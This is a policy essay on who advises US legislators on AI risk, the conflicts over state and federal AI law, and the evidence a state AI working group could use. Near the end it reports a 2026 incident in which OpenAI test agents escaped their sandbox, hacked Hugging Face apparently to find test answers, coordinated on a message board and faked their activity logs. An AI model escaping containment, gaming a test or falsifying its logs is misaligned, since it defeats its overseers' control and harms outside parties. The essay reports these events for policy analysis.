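The White House proposed ending JRI in fiscal 2026. Congress kept the programme but cut its funding from $32 million to $19 million (Solomon and Pearl 2026, *DOJ Budget in Focus*). Congress reduced the Justice Department's competitive and formula grants as a whole by only about 1 percent, so the cut of roughly 40 percent to JRI was a judgement on that programme. In the same act, members of both parties gave $938 million to projects they chose for their own districts, most of it for police and prosecutors.

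Meanwhile, six months after fiscal 2025 ended, the department's Office of Justice Programs had awarded only about 44 percent of that year's money. The Bureau of Justice Assistance opened JRI's share to competition on May 8, 2026, in *BJA FY25 Justice Reinvestment Initiative* (2026). The Bureau had kept the program's name but changed almost everything else.

| | JRI before 2025 | The 2026 competition |
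| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the grant | Providers, which assist states | State, local and tribal governments |
| Money for a state or locality | Up to $500,000 for Phase II | Up to $4 million over three years |
| Who must sign | Leaders of all three branches | The government's chief executive |
| Typical subject | Why the prison population is growing | Any urgent problem in the justice system |

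The Bureau offered $19 million and expected to make 5 to 12 awards. Its examples of suitable projects included shortages of prison officers, drones that carry contraband, facial recognition, court delays, and reviews of penalties for violent or drug crimes. Providers could not apply, but an applicant could still propose something close to the old method and hire a provider to do it.

The larger grants have an advantage, since a county that wins $2 million will have four times the maximum a whole state could get for Phase II. But a governor can apply without the legislature's minority leader, the speaker or the chief justice, and can choose the consultant. The study may be good, but the minority party will have no particular reason to trust it.

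The Bureau also gives priority to applicants that support immigration enforcement or enforce bans on urban camping. Every state or local award will require compliance with a federal law that bars governments from restricting the exchange of immigration information with federal authorities. Many Democratic-controlled states and cities limit their cooperation with immigration officers, so they will find it harder to win the money or may refuse to apply. The old rules required a state to show support from both parties to join the program.

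Congress may keep the programme alive in this form. The Office of Justice Programs' *Summary of Requirements* for fiscal 2027 again removes the whole $19 million. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee kept JRI at $19 million in the report accompanying its spending bill, although a Republican president had requested nothing. The committee approved the bill in May 2026 by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), and it went to the full House on May 15 (House of Representatives, *H.R. 8845*, 2026). The committee's figure is not binding until both chambers and the president agree on a final act, which for fiscal 2026 happened four months into the fiscal year.

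Support in Congress is narrower than the programme's reputation suggests. In March 2026, 44 members of the House signed a letter asking the committee to continue funding what they called a bipartisan initiative. Forty-three were Democrats, and the other was Carol Miller, a West Virginia Republican who helped lead the appeal. She also helped lead a request for Second Chance Act money, which 95 members signed.

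By late summer the department was offering fiscal 2026 money for related work. The CSG Justice Center's *DOJ Announces $211M in Federal Funding Opportunities for Reentry Programs* (2026) lists five competitions, none for JRI, with deadlines between September 24 and October 2. They cover subjects such as prison education, opioid treatment and mental health. The 2026 competition does not restore the providers' cancelled awards, so providers would have to return to JRI as contractors or partners of governments that win grants.

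A few state projects have continued. West Virginia's leaders returned to JRI in 2025 because their jails were filling up and becoming expensive. The work covers people awaiting trial as well as those serving sentences. New York is using the programme to improve how it collects and reports corrections data. Kentucky received recommendations on domestic violence in December 2024, and its leaders were still considering them in March 2026.

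## Who advises legislators on AI risk today

A few states were still using JRI in 2026, but nobody appears to offer state leaders similar help on AI risk. Pew and the CSG Justice Center have both dealt with AI, but mainly as a tool that government agencies might use.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of the bills deal with everyday uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The bills that come closest to AI risk are a smaller number that deal with frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable systems.

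The people who advise on AI bills differ in who invites them, who pays them and whether they write the text. It is harder to tell which party trusts them, because most of the evidence is about who joins a group, who stays away and who attacks it.

### The legislators' own associations

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) serves legislators and their staff in every state. State dues pay for much of its work, along with grants and corporate sponsors. In July 2026 Cindy Ryu, a Washington Democrat, and Paul Cutler, a Utah Republican, presented a draft AI policy at its annual summit. The draft, in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026), calls for the federal government to require tests of the most advanced systems before release, such as tests of whether they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

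Legislators from both parties can put AI risk on an agenda together. But NCSL addresses these policies to Congress, and they don't help a member decide what her own state should do. The draft also strongly opposes any federal override of state AI laws. That is natural for an association of state legislatures, but it means NCSL can't be a neutral adviser on whether federal law should override state law on AI.

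The Council of State Governments, the Justice Center's parent, held a two-day AI workshop in Sacramento for nearly 30 western legislators (Patel, 2025, *Shaping the Future of AI*). The Council's western branch ran it with a centre at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Researchers explained how AI systems fail, how they affect young workers and how much water data centres use. A Colorado Democrat and a Utah Republican described their states' laws.

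The workshop's proposals included outside testing of AI systems and reports of failures. None dealt with a system that escapes its developer's control or helps someone carry out a mass attack. The workshop also lasted only two days, while a JRI project takes months. The organisers planned follow-up interviews with some of the legislators, which might show whether anyone used what they learned.

The Council has also published a report on state AI laws, which Government Technology summarises. Pew Charitable Trusts' main contribution, *States Governments Seek to Leverage AI's Promise While Mitigating Its Hazards* (2025), covers what states might gain or lose by using AI in their own agencies. Sara Friedman of the CSG Justice Center told the Center for Justice Innovation, a nonprofit that works on court reform, that the justice system shouldn't use AI to deprive people of liberty. The nonpartisan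 Council on Criminal Justice has a task force on AI in criminal justice, and its *Artificial Intelligence* mentions that a bipartisan group of state legislators spoke with that council before the task force began. These organisations know a good deal about AI in prisons and courts, but none of this work is about AI risk.

The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonpartisan nonprofit, has placed scientists in the state legislature's offices for a year at a time for more than a decade, and in 2025 it opened an academy for legislators, with AI as a subject, according to Government Technology's *Academy on AI Offers Educational Resources to Lawmakers*. The scientists work on whatever their office handles, so AI risk is only one of many subjects they might be asked about.

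#### Commissions without analysts

Most states already have something like a working group. Patel counts 61 AI commissions in 41 states, and the Kansas Health Institute (2026), a nonprofit research group, compares who convenes such bodies and who sits on them. States have argued over who gets a seat. In Maryland, the House passed a bill for an AI working group with no seats for public-interest groups, and the Senate added seats for academics, civil liberties and consumer groups, and a labour federation's technology institute (Electronic Privacy Information Center [EPIC], *Maryland Legislature Passes AI Working Group Bill After Incorporating Civil Society Feedback*, 2025). EPIC was among the groups that wanted those seats.

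A law that creates a commission doesn't by itself provide analysts. The members can hear witnesses, but a witness from an AI company and one from a campaign group may present different facts, and nobody at the hearing has the job of checking both.

Some legislators have organised across states instead. Future Caucus, a group for young legislators, formed a bipartisan task force of twelve and promised hearings and closed briefings with experts (Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy*). In November 2025, the Republican attorney general of Utah and the Democratic attorney general of North Carolina started a task force to write "basic safeguards" for AI developers, in partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft (Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025)). This task force is also bipartisan, but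 OpenAI and Microsoft would have to follow the safeguards they are helping to develop.

### The multistate group and its convener

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, created the largest channel for advising legislators on AI risk. He told Pluribus News in May 2023 that he wanted legislators to compare notes before each state wrote its own AI law, and more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. Several of them had asked the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, to act as an independent facilitator, according to Tech Policy Press' *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*.

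By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had more than 200 members from over 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) ran open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. A steering committee chose the topics. *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (FPF, 2024) lists the committee's eleven members, who were seven Democratic legislators, three Republican legislators from Alaska, Florida and Texas, and an official from California's privacy agency.

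The Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) work with legislators was closer to justice reinvestment than any other effort to advise them on AI. Legislators issued the invitations and set the agenda, and the nonprofit supplied free staff. The main difference was that FPF got over 90 percent of its funding from the private sector. It describes its work as helping companies and policymakers find practical solutions. Pew could be accused of having a view on prisons, but it didn't depend on funding from companies that ran them.

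#### The bills

In December 2024 the group published an open letter calling for state AI laws and announced that members would draft model bills. The group cautioned in the letter that a model bill from some members would not imply endorsement by the others, according to IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* reports that steering committee members introduced closely related bills in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas.

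The bills dealt with discrimination. A company that made AI for decisions such as hiring would have to tell its customers about the system's training data, and the customers would have to assess the system for bias. A legislator worried about AI risk would have found little in the bills, although the group had gathered more state lawmakers around AI than anyone else.

None of the four bills survived in its original form:

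- Colorado passed its bill in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect.
- Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed his state's bill in March 2025.
- The Texas sponsor, Republican Giovanni Capriglione, replaced his with a much weaker version the same month.
- Connecticut's failed twice.

In 2026 Connecticut passed SB 5. The law regulates frontier developers and adds rules on chatbots, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a page from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups.

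#### The attack from the right

Free-market writers noticed that the bills were similar. In February 2025, *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, an article by the policy analyst Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compared them to the European Union's AI law. An opinion piece on Fox News that month accused the Biden administration, big technology companies and FPF of quietly bringing sweeping regulation to the states. Consumer groups also disliked the bills, because a company could avoid the main duties by having a person approve the AI's decisions.

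On February 25, 2025, FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, announced that FPF would stop supporting the group because misperceptions about it might damage FPF's reputation as nonpartisan. In the same statement he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that Europe's approach would not work in America. Six weeks later Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to FPF asking for a list of its AI meetings and the names of its lobbyists and of staff who had worked with the group (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

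Some of Cruz's criticisms were sound. FPF had received federal grants in February 2024 and announced them as support for President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump revoked that order, FPF changed the announcement's title and removed the references to equity. FPF had also refused to name the group's members outside the steering committee. That secrecy is hard to defend in a group that prepares legislation, and JRI working groups published their membership.

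His account of FPF's influence was weaker. He listed three state "laws" that FPF had helped develop, but Youngkin had already vetoed the Virginia one and Capriglione had abandoned the Texas one. Polonetsky had said that FPF played no part in the Texas bill, and that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which is also one of the most trusted conservative voices on prison reform. Polonetsky also said that the federal grants had not paid for the multistate group.

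Maroney's description of the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) role doesn't quite fit either. He told Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) that FPF had been "purely providing administrative support". But in its review of state bills from 2023 and 2024, FPF said it had engaged directly with policymakers on numerous proposals. That sounds like what a JRI provider does, and defending it openly would have been easier than calling it administration.

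FPF was also politically exposed in a way that JRI providers usually weren't. Individual legislators had invited it, but no state's leaders had signed a letter on its behalf. No Republican governor or speaker had publicly committed to the process when a Republican senator attacked it. Even a signed letter might not have been enough, as Ricketts showed in Nebraska.

#### What replaced it

In April 2025 Maroney said the group was "on pause". In May, members were writing a letter opposing a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Democratic members were looking for Republicans to sign it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

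Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy then offered to host a new group. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes the group's first meeting on September 26, 2025. Legislators on a steering committee choose the topics, attendance is by invitation, and nobody may attribute what a participant says. Lobbyists do not fund the forum, and it aims to produce knowledge instead of bills. This makes it harder to attack than FPF was, but a legislator who needs a bill by February must find help writing it elsewhere.

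Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, started a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" on the messaging app Signal. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that it had nine members from seven states, all Democrats. They exchange bill language and check whether lobbyists are telling them all the same thing.

The chat has affected the text of at least one law. Bores and his co-sponsor removed a section on outside audits from New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, after members in other states warned that companies would treat the section, which the sponsors thought lobbying had weakened, as the most that any state should ask for. Republican legislators have no access to this useful advice from people who have no clients.

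### California's expert group

California consulted a group of experts after an AI safety bill failed. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the attorney general sue them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill over opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

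In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe happened. But he objected to a rule that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes him. He also thought a bill based on training cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom then asked three people to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, which made the group more credible to the bill's opponents, but she also ran an AI company, which gave her a financial interest in the study's conclusions. Most of the others who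 wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) worked at Stanford or Berkeley. One of them, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, later taught a session at the Sacramento workshop, which suggests that legislators are drawing on few experts.

The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version on June 17. It used past cases in which an industry knew more about a danger than the public did, such as tobacco, to consider what information a government should demand. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* summarizes the group's recommendation as "trust but verify". The group recommended that developers report serious incidents and publish more about how they test for danger, and that the state revise its definition of which models are covered as the technology changes. It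 took no position on any particular bill.

#### From the report to SB 53

In July 2025 Wiener amended a second bill already under way, SB 53, to add duties for frontier developers that followed the report. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and could not punish employees who warned of serious danger. The bill left out the audits and most of the liability in SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

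The report probably mattered a great deal to that result. Newsom could hardly dismiss evidence he had requested from his own experts, and Wiener could cite them to defend each duty in the bill. JRI's letter of request works in a similar way. But Newsom had objected to specific parts of SB 1047, and Wiener might have won his signature simply by dropping them. The AI company Anthropic also endorsed the new bill, which may have helped.

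The 37–0 Senate vote in the committee's record shows little about what Republicans thought of the group's advice. At least seven Republicans voted yes, since Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats. But the Senate voted before the final report appeared, on a version of the bill without the main duties for developers.

The group's membership also differed from that of a JRI working group. It had no legislators, prosecutors or company executives who had to accept the result, and its leaders were chosen by one Democratic governor in a state where Democrats also controlled the legislature. It could write a clear report because nobody had to negotiate it. Nebraska's group would have had an easier job under the same conditions, but Ricketts might then have found its report just as easy to ignore.

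### Advisers in Congress

Congress relies partly on fellows placed by outside organisations. The AAAS has sent scientists to work there since the 1970s. TechCongress, a nonprofit founded in 2016, places engineers and computer scientists in congressional offices for about a year, mostly with money from foundations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service does the same for people who specialise in AI and biotechnology. Each office chooses its fellows and assigns their work, so a fellow can help draft a bill, and members of either party can host one.

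Fellows closely fit Hall and Deardorff's theory of free labour for a willing legislator, but their funding raises the question of what the donor gets. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of work on AI risk, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics thought the fellows would push Congress towards the funder's concerns. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda. Even if it promotes none, its fellows can affect what Congress works on, because an office with a free expert on AI catastrophe is more likely to spend time on the subject.

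Universities also brief members of Congress. Princeton held House and Senate briefings on companion chatbots in December 2025, according to Princeton SPIA's *Princeton AI Dialogues*. The American Innovation Policy Forum, which former Obama and Biden officials advise, planned for its fellows to brief lawmakers from autumn 2026. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) describes the forum's aim as shaping the Democratic vision for AI before the 2028 election, so Republicans have little reason to consult it.

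The federal government's own experts are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test companies' models, with the companies' consent, for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Few people outside the companies know as much about the most capable systems. But the Center answers to the commerce secretary, and its job is to work with developers, not to advise legislatures. In his letter to FPF, Cruz demanded every document that mentioned the old institute, so some Republicans may distrust the Center for its origins alone.

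In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after an AI failure, caucus members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. This could be quick, but Congress's understanding of an incident may then depend on whom those members know, and some of their contacts may work for the company responsible.

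### Groups that bring their own bills

Some advisers supply draft legislation. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is an association of mostly Republican state legislators, funded mainly by companies and foundations. Its technology task force brings legislators together with private industry and policy experts to write policy (ALEC, 2026). This work produced the *State AI Policy Toolkit*, which favours a "light-touch, pro-innovation approach" and offers seven model policies that a legislator can introduce almost unchanged.

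In California, an outside group that proposes a bill and helps write it is called its sponsor. The sponsors of SB 1047 included Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI rules, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Encode also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, a group that works on frontier safety laws. These advocacy groups worked with Wiener on the wording of SB 53, whose principles came from the governor's experts.

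Each side thinks the other's money disqualifies its advice. In late 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that also receives Open Philanthropy money, should have registered as a foreign agent, as US law requires of people who lobby for foreign interests. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), his evidence was that the Centre had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, lobbied federal officials and spoken at a Senate forum. Any research institute does much of this, and whether it required registration is a legal question. The wider complaint, that a few wealthy donors pay for a large share of the advice on AI catastrophe, is fair.

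Supporters of safety laws answer that companies spend far more. Members of the Democratic chat told Axios that lobbyists went from state to state and sometimes gave different legislators different accounts. Super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. Bores was running for Congress, so he had an interest in presenting the industry as his opponent. Still, a legislator who faces such spending in the next election will find it hard to treat the industry's briefings as impartial.

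The dispute reached the courts in 2025. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded his private communications with legislators about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups that criticised it.

The table compares the main channels by who invites them, who pays, who drafts and which party trusts them.

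| Channel | Who invites it | Who pays | Who drafts bills | Which party trusts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSL and CSG | Member states | State dues, grants, sponsors | Mostly legislators themselves | Both take part |
| Multistate group, until 2025 | Interested legislators | FPF, mostly with company money | Individual members | Democrats and some state Republicans |
| Princeton forum | Princeton invites the legislators | Princeton hosts it | Nobody | Too new to judge |
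| California expert group | The governor | Its authors held university or research posts | The senator and outside groups | Democrats, mainly |
| Democratic chat | Its members | Nobody | Its members | Democrats |
| Congressional fellows | Each office | Mostly foundations | The office, with the fellow's help | Offices of both parties |
| ALEC | Its members | Companies and foundations | Legislators and companies | Republicans |
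| Safety groups | A bill's author | Donors | The group and the author | Mostly Democrats |

NCSL and CSG have members from both parties but don't offer months of analysis on AI. The advisers who do the detailed work usually begin by working with one legislator or one party. In JRI, leaders of both parties asked the same analysts to do that work, but they have not yet publicly done so on AI.

### The fight over state laws

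Any adviser to state legislators also has to consider whether Congress will override, or preempt, state laws regulating frontier developers. The House voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1.

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC denies that the Commission or the president has the power to override state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes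 that none of the administration's main attempts was a statute.

States kept legislating on AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington security policy think tank CSIS, groups California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as measures with the same core priorities. Two more California bills concern outside checks on developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors.

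Republicans disagree among themselves about preemption, which matters to anyone hoping to advise both parties. Americans for Prosperity, the conservative group founded by the Koch brothers, organised a letter asking Congress for a temporary override (Americans for Prosperity (2026)). But Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who spoke at the Sacramento workshop, opposes a broad override. On December 1, 2026, he told a Washington panel that he would reintroduce a bill he had withdrawn earlier that year, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The National Governors Association reached a bipartisan position in November. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the governors want Washington to handle national and international risks and the states to regulate how people use AI in areas they already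 oversee.

Dagan and Teles doubted that conservatives would support a cause that called for more regulation. Fiefia's bill and the Texas Public Policy Foundation's work with Capriglione are early signs that some will. But this is weak evidence from only two states, and both legislators had to withdraw or weaken their first bills.

The main bill in Congress began as a bipartisan proposal. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed national rules that would override some state laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July they introduced the proposal as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of very large models and would stop states from adding new requirements for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports.

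Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. North Carolina's justice reinvestment project, by contrast, kept both parties' support through a similar change of control.

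The old version would have left a state working group on frontier AI with little to decide for three years, while Trahan's version would set a federal minimum that the group could build on. Neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), so state legislatures will probably start their 2027 sessions with the powers they have now.

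## What an AI working group would have to work from

When the CSG Justice Center studied Texas in 2007, the state had decades of its own prison records, prison costs came out of its own budget, and the legislature could change nearly every law involved. An AI working group would have much less to work from, because private companies hold most of the records, the worst possible events have never happened, and nobody can show a state how much money a safer AI system would save it.

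### The records a state can get

California's SB 53 is the oldest reporting law on AI risk. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every developer of such a model must report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

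A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
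- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke that behaviour don't count.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. Legislators can't insist on seeing a report, and the law gives outside analysts no access.

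From January 2027, the emergency office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. Only a few companies are large enough to matter here, so keeping them anonymous may mean leaving out most of the useful detail.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares the two deadlines. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish yearly reports starting in 2028.

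From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act also has rules on access to the audit results and on publishing them, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so these audits could become the best source of information any state has.

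| Source | Who can see it | Published by late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California incident reports | The emergency office, and others if officials share them | No. First summary due in 2027 |
| California summaries of internal risks | Emergency office staff who need them | No |
| New York incident reports | The new financial services office | No. Yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois audits | Depends on the Act's access rules | No. Audits start in 2028 |
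| Company frameworks and model reports | Anyone, with some parts removed | Yes |
| Tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Anyone, for the results they release | Some |
| State agencies' lists of their own AI systems | Varies by state | In some states |

Companies write the public documents themselves and may remove trade secrets and security details, though they must say why. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a new model. OpenAI denied it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). A working group would have no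 way to settle such a dispute. A prison department's figures are easier to test because they can be checked against a count of prisoners.

METR, a research nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, run their own tests on leading models. They know much more than any state agency, but they usually need the companies' cooperation to test a model before its release. California's two bills on outside checkers, SB 813 and AB 1405, have become law.

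The only AI records a state fully owns are those on its own use of AI. Connecticut, for example, has required a yearly inventory of its agencies' AI systems since 2023. Such an inventory would help an emergency planner work out which public services would stop if the state had to switch a system off, but it would not show whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

### What people agree on about the Hugging Face attack

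The break-ins of summer 2026 are a good test of whether legislators could start from shared facts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the main one. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The AI agents got online through a flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test.

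Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. An independent report by METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

OpenAI, its victim and the outside investigators all agree on the outline of this account, which is more agreement than there is on most questions about AI risk. Their agreement is enough to establish that AI agents can leave a test and break into another company without being told to.

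None of these facts came from California's reporting law. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes that kind of test. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. Another official might have decided that the attack counted, if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

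People disagree much more about what OpenAI knew. The company had noticed irregular activity in May, but it limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, to the period from June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, then served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on November 16.

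California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. It also describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has tested the allegations.

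This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to copy justice reinvestment. A corrections director who signs the letter of request can hand over the records, but no state official can promise an AI company's records. If the attorney general of OpenAI's home state gets mostly blog posts in response to a subpoena, an out-of-state analyst making a friendly request is unlikely to get more.

Even the disclosed numbers are hard to use. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. That is a rate of at least 0.8 percent if there were 10,000 test runs, but at least 0.008 percent if there were a million. To tell whether the problem is getting worse, a legislator needs the number of runs, which the state does not have.

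Experts also disagree about what the attack means. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". She thinks the agents were doing the task OpenAI had given them, with a badly designed reward. Senator Scott Wiener thinks the attack proved earlier warnings of catastrophe right.

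A working group doesn't need to settle this. Democrats and Republicans who disagreed about why prisons were full could still agree on a law. Similarly, one legislator could see the attack as careless software testing and another as an early sign of something much worse, and both could want the state to hear about the next one sooner.

### A danger with no track record

Prison forecasters can look up how long burglars stayed in prison in each of the past ten years. An AI working group would have no such record for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. It could also infer little about the likelihood of a catastrophe from the years without one. Even if the chance were 50 percent a year, there would be a one in sixteen chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe. Four such years would be the normal result whether the annual chance were 1 percent or one in a million, though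 a legislator would want to treat those two risks very differently.

The systems also change every year, so a record of what last year's models did is only a rough guide to next year's. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the result an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. A state that acts early may lock in a bad policy, while one that waits may suffer serious harm first. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce the missing evidence.

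Forecasts can't fill the gap. Serious forecasters differ by decades on when AI will match people at most kinds of work, and some doubt that it ever will. The Texas forecast was wrong too, but the Legislative Budget Board could see the error within two years and issue a new forecast. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2050, legislators will have to vote long before they know who was closer.

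Near misses are more promising because they happen often enough to count. Air safety regulators learn a lot from planes that almost collided. Counting near misses requires a much lower reporting threshold than SB 53 sets, and the two sides have moved closer on this. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on making companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI had asked the state to widen the law to cover serious incidents during training and testing. If California requires these reports, its analysts could have dozens a year instead of none.

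### No savings to share

Justice reinvestment gave both parties at least a forecast of savings to share. A law that makes an AI catastrophe less likely comes with no such forecast, because preventing a catastrophe doesn't reduce any existing spending.

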